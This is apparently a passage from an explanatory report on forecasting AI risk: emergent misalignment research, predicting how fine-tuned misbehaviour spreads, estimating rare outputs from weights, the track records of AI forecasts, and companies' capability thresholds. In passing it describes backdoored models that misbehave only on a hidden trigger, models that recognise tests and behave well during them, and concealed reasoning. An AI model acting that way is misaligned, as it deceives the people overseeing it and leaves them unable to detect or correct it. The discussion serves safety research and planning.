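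Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Other results fit this explanation less well. In *Position* (2026), models trained on harmless but unusual data, such as aesthetic preferences, gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, comparable to the rate after training on insecure code. It is hard to see why training on aesthetic preferences would bring out a villainous character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the data, and finds only limited evidence that it produces a stable change inside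 the network. The measurements are also disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate changed substantially when a different judge graded the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad effect as still "contested".

So researchers can control the behaviour fairly well without agreeing on why it happens. They found the toxic persona feature by comparing a normal model with models that were already misbehaving. This method could not have predicted the first case of emergent misalignment, though it may help to detect later ones.

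### Forecasting the spread without explaining it

People can sometimes predict how far bad behaviour will spread from behaviour alone. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they also gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

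Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and q is the rate on the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate is 84%, the forecast repair rate is 54%.

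The researchers then left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive flattery, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. One of the exceptions was a model with a slope of 0.16 when the training subject was extreme sports and the other was medicine, while the remaining four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Anyone using the common line would have greatly overestimated how fast that model's medical advice would get worse.

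Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line itself, but the choice of which layers to train did change it. In the medicine and home repair example, the slope was 0.63 when training altered only the first three layers and 0.37 when it altered only the last three. A developer could therefore limit the spread of unsafe advice by training only later layers. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Nobody has fully explained either result.

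To use the line, a developer must first train the model and measure it on the original subject. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict problems before any training. They built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. When a case where the misbehaviour increased was randomly paired with one where it didn't, the best of the leading language models gave the first a higher probability 65% of the time. Some did no better than guessing. Models that tried to predict their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

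Chen and colleagues' own system reached 80%. One language model reads the training data and reports anything in it that might corrupt a model. Another model uses the report to rate how coherently the data encourages each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and the system takes the highest rating as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts. For each kind of misbehaviour, a simple formula then combines these ratings with how often it has increased in other models and how common it was before training. The formula depends almost entirely on the breadth measure, which suggests that the overall character of the data matters more than its subject.

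The system's Brier score was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew that figure and always answered 22% would have scored about 0.172. The system therefore did better than the base rate, but not by much. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the forecasts from the same ratings, it ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

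The benchmark measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. The researchers also used their system to remove suspicious examples from real training data. This usually improved the models' multiple-choice answers, but the benefit was unclear in longer, open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. Each dataset had only about 1,000 examples.

### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

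The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit, wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. It would calculate this from a network's weights, also called parameters, without running the network.

A single artificial neuron shows why this might work. Suppose the neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. Estimating its average output to within about 0.01 by sampling takes about 3,400 random inputs, but a line of calculus gives the exact answer, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The advantage is greater for rare events. The output exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million inputs, so a million samples would probably contain no case, while the formula for the bell curve gives the probability directly.

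A network contains many layers of such neurons, and the numbers that reach the later layers no longer follow a perfect bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates their distribution. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple feed-forward network.) The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For greater accuracy, it also tracks further quantities, called cumulants, that describe how the numbers depart from a bell curve. Each extra order of cumulants improves the estimate but lengthens the calculation.

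For a network n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best method in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better for rare outputs. With the computing power needed to run a network a million times, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%.

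These networks had random weights, though, so they had learned nothing. Training creates patterns among the neurons that the method does not track. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center says that even matching sampling on one trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough, and language models have billions of parameters. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody can write one for what people will ask a chatbot.

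ARC began with language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small transformers and got their best results from importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion by splitting the event into stages. If an event requires eight stages and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is one in 100 million, which a few hundred samples per stage can roughly estimate. But the event here is the model outputting one particular token, whereas a harmful plan can take countless forms.

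ARC hopes eventually to detect deception during training, even in a model that behaves well on every training example. It conjectures that anything people can estimate by random sampling, they can estimate at least as well from a network's structure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC calls this the matching sampling principle, which no one has proved. For now, the statistical extrapolation that Jones and colleagues applied to Claude is cruder than ARC's calculation but works on models that people use.

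### When only the mechanism would help

Emergent misalignment was unforeseen and is still not fully explained, but it was easy to detect. If 5.9% of a model's answers are misaligned, 50 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one. A developer who routinely asked each fine-tuned model a few dozen questions unrelated to its training would have caught the problem in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues also found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution, because quick recoveries in its own experiments depended on the length of the example answers, and models could then become misaligned again. A developer can therefore prepare for common misbehaviour without foreseeing it or knowing how the model reasons, provided the tests go beyond the subject of the training.

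Betley's team also made a version that such tests would miss. It wrote insecure code and was misaligned only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could have asked a great many questions without finding the problem. Someone with access to the training data might find the trigger there. A developer with neither the data nor the trigger could find the problem only by looking inside the network.

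A model's past behaviour is also compatible with very different later behaviour if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, or if it meets a situation unlike any that people have tested. The same applies to a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, unless it follows the pattern of milder failures. In each case, an account of the mechanism could help distinguish between the possible behaviours.

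No current method provides such an account for a large model. Persona vectors and features detect traits that researchers have thought to look for, and they require access to the network, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Written reasoning is the easiest source to use, but it deserves the least trust when a model is hiding something. OpenAI concluded from its results on Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

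## How well people have forecast AI

Planners ask many questions that no scaling law or other formula can answer, such as what AI companies will earn next year, how worried the public will be, or when a company could do without its human researchers. To answer them, people have to weigh the available evidence and give a probability, a date or a range. They have made such forecasts about AI since at least 2019, and enough of the outcomes are now known to show where the forecasts tend to go wrong.

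### Making and scoring a forecast

In a survey, many people answer the same questions. In a tournament, forecasters compete to be accurate, sometimes for money, and may argue with one another before settling on an answer. Platforms such as Metaculus keep questions open for months or years, let people change their forecasts, and combine everyone's forecasts into one figure. A scenario is a detailed story about what might happen, with dates and numbers that readers can check later.

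For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gives it 60% scores 0.16. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives an average score of 0.33.

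Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, meaning the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.30 if she says 0% to sound decisive.

Good calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. Questions also differ in difficulty, so two forecasters' scores can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions.

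When the answer is a number, forecasters give a probability for every possible range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, "Will the value be at most x?", and averages the Brier scores over all x. An alternative, the log score, depends only on how much probability the forecaster put right around the true value, and it penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

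### Better than chance, but by how much?

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". About 70% of its forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over each question's range. The average log score, where higher is better, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

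Metaculus had already disputed a similar charge, made in an earlier analysis, that its AI forecasts were near chance, with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset of questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions with known answers, the community forecast scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. On 88 numerical questions, the community's CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly.

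Although the two sides used different questions and scores, they agree that Metaculus does worse on AI than on other subjects. A score of 0.207 is roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster would get by answering 30% or 70% to every question. That is clearly better than tossing a coin, but a planner who prepared only for the outcomes this forecaster called likely would be unprepared three times in ten.

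Prieto's findings about bias are more useful to a planner than the argument about chance. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so there was no bias over the whole tournament. When forecasters were too optimistic about progress, they were often very wrong. The true value was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If they had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

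### Mathematics gold, and hydrogen that stayed expensive

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many kinds of questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled when it was written.

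In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, which would give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
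|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate progress in every field. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 10,000.

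Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical forecaster in either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions had an advantage, since many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no better than assuming the trend would continue.

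### Forecasting 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of them were fairly new to AI, expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 or soon after, and worried about the consequences. They were probably more inclined than most people to overestimate AI progress. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

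| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
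| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts are much better than those of 2022. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the FrontierMath record rose to 24%. Their forecasts were too low for security and too high for software problems.

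They did worse on revenue, which they underestimated, and on public opinion, where they erred in the opposite direction. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who had known this and expected revenue to triple, as many did, would have forecast only $19 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

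Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, so her mistakes give an idea of how well even a very good forecaster can do. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to be only $17 billion. Forecasters are usually criticised for the opposite mistakes, underrating AI's test scores and overrating its practical use.

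### Abilities that had already arrived

Some forecasts are out of date when people make them. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

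The experts expected models to take years to match the virologists, but models could already do it. *AI and biological risk* reports that, on the same test, models outperform 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. By the experts' own reasoning, their estimate of the present risk should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. They may have understood biological weapons well but not known how good the models were. A test score doesn't prove that a model can help someone in a real laboratory, though.

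The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the institute's regular AI panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked for the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered most of the growth the other two groups had predicted, with more than seven months of the year left.

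The experts' forecast implies that the record would double about every 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon. At the more recent doubling time of 89 days, the record would have reached about 11 hours by the end of the year. The panel's median looks like an extrapolation of the older trend, though the panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

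### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 covering the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that earlier scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though the blog's author helped write *AI 2027*.

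Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The detail makes the scenario easy to check, but also makes it very unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has 20 steps, each 90% likely to follow from the last, the chance of all 20 happening is only 12%. A fairer test is whether events are moving in the scenario's direction, and how fast.

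The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, when the project had expected it to take about two months. The project predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. It thought the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and now puts the lead at 0 to 2 months. It had also described coding agents taking instructions through office chat programs, and concedes that this wasn't especially common.

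Other predictions were fairly accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. General-purpose agents appeared but struggled to attract many users, as predicted.

The 65% depends on the authors' decision to average over categories of prediction, which they made because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. Their graph of how long a task models could complete also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but 104% of the pace in one of their model's central projections. They deserve credit for publishing this, but nobody relying on the graph in 2025 could have known about the error.

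FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had worked on the original timing estimates and was the most cautious of the group. It expected "superhuman coders", AI systems that match a top company's best engineers at every coding task and are much faster and cheaper, in 2032. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecaster finds many parallels between the scenario and the events of the following year, and moves the estimate from 2032 to 2031. For example, Mythos Preview became good at hacking as a by-product of getting better at coding, and Anthropic withheld it from the public, both of which happen in the scenario.

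He also admits that he can't measure how much of a story is right. A reader who looks through a long scenario for matches will find some. He compares the sidelining of employees who worry about safety in the scenario with the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the resemblance is loose. China matters a great deal in the scenario but had played a much smaller part in reality.

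By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had slipped to late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks that models could complete was growing faster than the team had assumed.

The biggest change came on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

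Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that Anthropic is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Early in the year they had judged that contribution to be behind schedule. Less than three months before the November update, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by now. If METR is right, that near-term forecast was badly wrong.

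To make new forecasts, they kept only the model's simulated futures that had a 1.7-fold speed-up this month. In these, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. But if the model was wrong about how research works, the few simulations that happen to match the speed-up may be wrong about what comes next. Simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These dates deserve more weight than February 2027, though they still rely on METR's uncertain estimate.

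### Why forecasts go wrong

Forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that for many questions about AI, it is unclear which past cases count as similar. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity will expect decades of gradual change, whereas one who compares it with nuclear weapons may expect abrupt change. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers who ran a large survey of AI experts found this effect strong enough to warn that even the experts' average answer is not an accurate guide.

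People also disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's panel defines it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, and expects this to happen in 2050 if it does. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will meet a more demanding definition before 2028. The difference in definitions can't explain the gap between these forecasts, because the stricter definition has the earlier date.

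Vague definitions make it hard to learn from mistakes. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more precise before judging it, and then gave it about a 6% chance. Later events can also make a question impossible to score. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category that April.

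Much of the evidence is also private. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, weeks before the panel gave its forecasts, but didn't publish the result until May. Cotra registered her FrontierMath forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI probably already knew how good the model was. Neither she nor the panel could have obtained this information by being more careful.

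Nobody yet knows who is good at forecasting long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions was unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

Small probabilities are even harder to check. If the true yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 1.5%, as the biology experts estimated for more capable models, there is a 47% chance of no such epidemic in 50 years. If the risk is 0.3%, the chance is 86%. Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and safeguards need to be in place long before then.

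### Questions that people forecast well enough to plan on

People have forecast AI best when they predicted a regularly measured number about a year ahead and someone took the median of many forecasts, as with the 2025 benchmark forecasts. A planner can convert the errors in those forecasts into months. On Cybench, forecasters expected scores to rise 27 points over the year, but scores rose 47. If progress was steady, models reached the forecast level after about seven months instead of twelve. Someone who timed security improvements to the forecast would have been about five months late, so a six-month margin would have been enough.

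It also helps to compare any such forecast with a simple trend line, since groups of experts have yet to show that they can beat one. The comparison would have flagged the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours, because the recent trend pointed to about three times that. A large disagreement doesn't prove the experts wrong, but they should be able to explain it.

Forecasts of revenue and public concern are good enough to show the direction of change but not its size. Planners can also learn something from experts' views on what would happen if models gained an ability, but they should check the latest test results before accepting an expert's prediction of when models will gain it.

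No forecaster has a good enough record to justify planning around a single date for automated research or AGI. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved by about a year and a half between January and April 2026, and many safeguards take less than a year and a half to build. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

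## How forecasts enter preparedness plans

A forecast that is too vague to give a date may still be good enough to act on. A planner has to decide whether a harm is likely enough to be worth preparing for, and whether she has time to prepare before it happens. A rough forecast often answers the first question but not the second.

### When preparing pays

Preparing pays if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

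p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that preparation removes, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, the harm would cost $1,000 million, and the safeguard would remove 80% of that loss. The safeguard is worth its cost if p is above 10/800, or 1.25%.

If a forecaster can say only that the probability is between 5% and 40%, the planner still knows enough to decide, because the whole range is above the break-even point of 1.25%. Small errors near that point don't matter much either. If the true probability is 1.5% and she doesn't prepare, she saves $10 million and loses $12 million on average. If it is 20%, her average loss rises to $160 million for the same saving. So she needs a better forecast mainly when the range runs from well below 1.25% to well above it.

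The biology experts estimated the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if models had certain abilities. The threshold lies between these two figures, so with the costs above and a safeguard that lasts a year, preparing is worthwhile only at 1.5%. The planner could therefore decide whether to prepare by checking the latest test results for those abilities.

Timing changes the calculation. A safeguard helps only if the lead time is longer than the time it takes to build. If s is the chance that it will be ready in time, the rule becomes

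p × r × s × L > C

Suppose the harm becomes possible when models gain a certain ability, and forecasters think the ability is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months. The safeguard takes nine months to build. If the planner starts today, the chance that it will be ready in time is 15 in 24, and the break-even probability rises from 1.25% to 2%. If she waits six months for a better forecast, the chance falls to 9 in 24 and the break-even probability rises to 3.3%. (This treats a late safeguard as worthless, which is too harsh if the harm could happen more than once.)

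If p is 10%, preparing is worth the cost in both cases, but waiting six months reduces the average loss prevented from $50 million to $30 million. Waiting for a better forecast would therefore make sense only if the forecast were worth more than $20 million. Even a reliable alarm would not help if it gave three months' notice and the safeguard took nine months to put in place.

### From a danger to a threshold

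The companies that build the most advanced models don't publish calculations like these. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how they set them. Experts first work out how a harm such as a biological attack by people with little training could happen. They then identify the obstacles that currently stop such people and the model abilities that would remove those obstacles.

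OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. For biology, a model reaches "High" if it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development if the model reaches Critical.

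OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if someone can measure the ability behind it. It put models' ability to survive and copy themselves on a separate list for further research, partly because nobody had worked out the danger in enough detail. A company can therefore worry about an ability without having a threshold for it.

Testers rarely measure a dangerous ability directly. The cheapest method is to compare a new model's scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe. If the new model does better, testers can check whether it helps people past a particular obstacle to an attack, for example by guiding novices through laboratory procedures. The most expensive method is to have people carry out a harmless imitation of an attack, with and without the model's help.

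To get any lead time, a developer also needs a warning level below the threshold. The fullest plan for this is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders'. The developer fits scaling laws to its test results to estimate how much computing power would take a model past each threshold. Staff regularly send the chief executive forecasts of when that will happen. Once its models are close to the frontier, the developer may not train a larger one until it has written a safety case and an outside organisation has approved it. The safety case must argue that the new model won't cross a threshold without the right safeguards.

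METR's template calls for a new round of tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year because developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress runs twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase takes less than four months. A company that needs six months to build its safeguards would have them ready before a fourfold increase at the first rate, but not at the second.

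### What the companies promise

The companies' own plans make less use of forecasts than METR's template does.

| Plan | When the developer tests | Safety margin | Use of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Before any release that might plausibly reach a new threshold | No fixed size | To start on safeguards early and decide whether to test during development |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No fixed interval, but a risk report every 3 to 6 months | No fixed size | To judge whether AI research is about to speed up sharply |
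| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Regularly, and when a model may be an exceptional advance | An alert level below each threshold | To set the alert level |
| METR's template | At every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every 6 months | Argued in each safety case | To estimate when models will reach each threshold |

OpenAI described its first plan, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect". In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to take extra care with models it forecasts will reach the Critical level. But the plan doesn't specify who makes these forecasts, how far ahead they should extend or how to score them.

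Google DeepMind sets its alert level at the point where a model might reach the threshold before the next round of tests, which requires a rough forecast. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert level for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the threshold within months. The company's first plan, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the 2025 version has no such schedule.

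In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also set numerical requirements, calling for a sixfold margin of effective compute between the last test and a dangerous model, and for tests every three months. In October 2024 it dropped the margin and asked its testers for informal estimates instead. Anthropic (2026) explains in a log of changes that its methods couldn't confidently predict such a margin, and that testers in one area had not designed their tests to establish one. Anthropic thought the risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to test often instead of improving their tests.

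In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and weakened the link between thresholds and action. It had previously promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It now promises a delay only in certain situations. For example, it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one too, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's honesty about what it can promise, but says it is unclear whether the change will do more good than harm.

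The policy change alters what a forecast implies for anyone who plans around Anthropic's thresholds. Under the old policy, a forecast that its models would cross a threshold in March implied that Anthropic would have adequate safeguards in place or pause by March. Now it implies that Anthropic will carry out whatever safeguards it has planned and publish its reasons for going ahead.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic has revised the wording of its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. In the current version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration if it continued. The threshold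 would not be met if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, just below double, but the range around that estimate extends well above double. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's, which is the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If skilled investigators with inside access can't tell whether a company has crossed the threshold, a forecast of when it will can't be very precise.

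### The duty to give a date

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which experts completed in July 2025, requires signatories to forecast timing, which these plans do not. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. Signatories must also explain their assumptions and uncertainty.

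The Code requires companies to give a regulator forecasts that they might otherwise have made only privately. These forecasts include a distribution of dates, which planners need to work out the chance that a safeguard will be ready in time. However, the Code doesn't require anyone to score the estimates afterwards, so a company could give a very wide range every year and never learn anything from it.

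The public may not see the estimates. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of its plan for complying with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework defines three tiers for cyberattacks, and the third has the same definition as the Critical threshold. The chapter on assessing risk gives no date for reaching that tier, though regulators may have received an estimate that isn't in the public summary.

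OpenAI concluded that it had a model at this level about three months later. An estimate published in May would have been one of the first forecasts of a dangerous ability that anyone could check against the outcome. It would also have shown how much notice OpenAI had.

### What tests of today's models leave open

A test of one model is weak evidence about the next, and it can miss abilities even in the model tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in its first tests. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. A margin based on effective compute would not have protected against this jump, because nobody had trained the model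 further.

For this reason, OpenAI treats each test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, but minimum estimates are hard to extrapolate. If one model scores 5% on a test and the next scores 20%, the rise could come from a more capable model or from more skilful testing.

Barnett and Thiergart also question the warning levels. These work only if models gain some easier ability before the dangerous one, with enough time between them for a test. The gap may be shorter than the testing interval, or the same improvement may produce both abilities at once, in which case more frequent tests wouldn't help. Nobody has measured these gaps for most dangerous abilities, so the objection is serious, though the earlier evidence on multi-step tasks suggests that testers can sometimes see part of an ability well before the whole.

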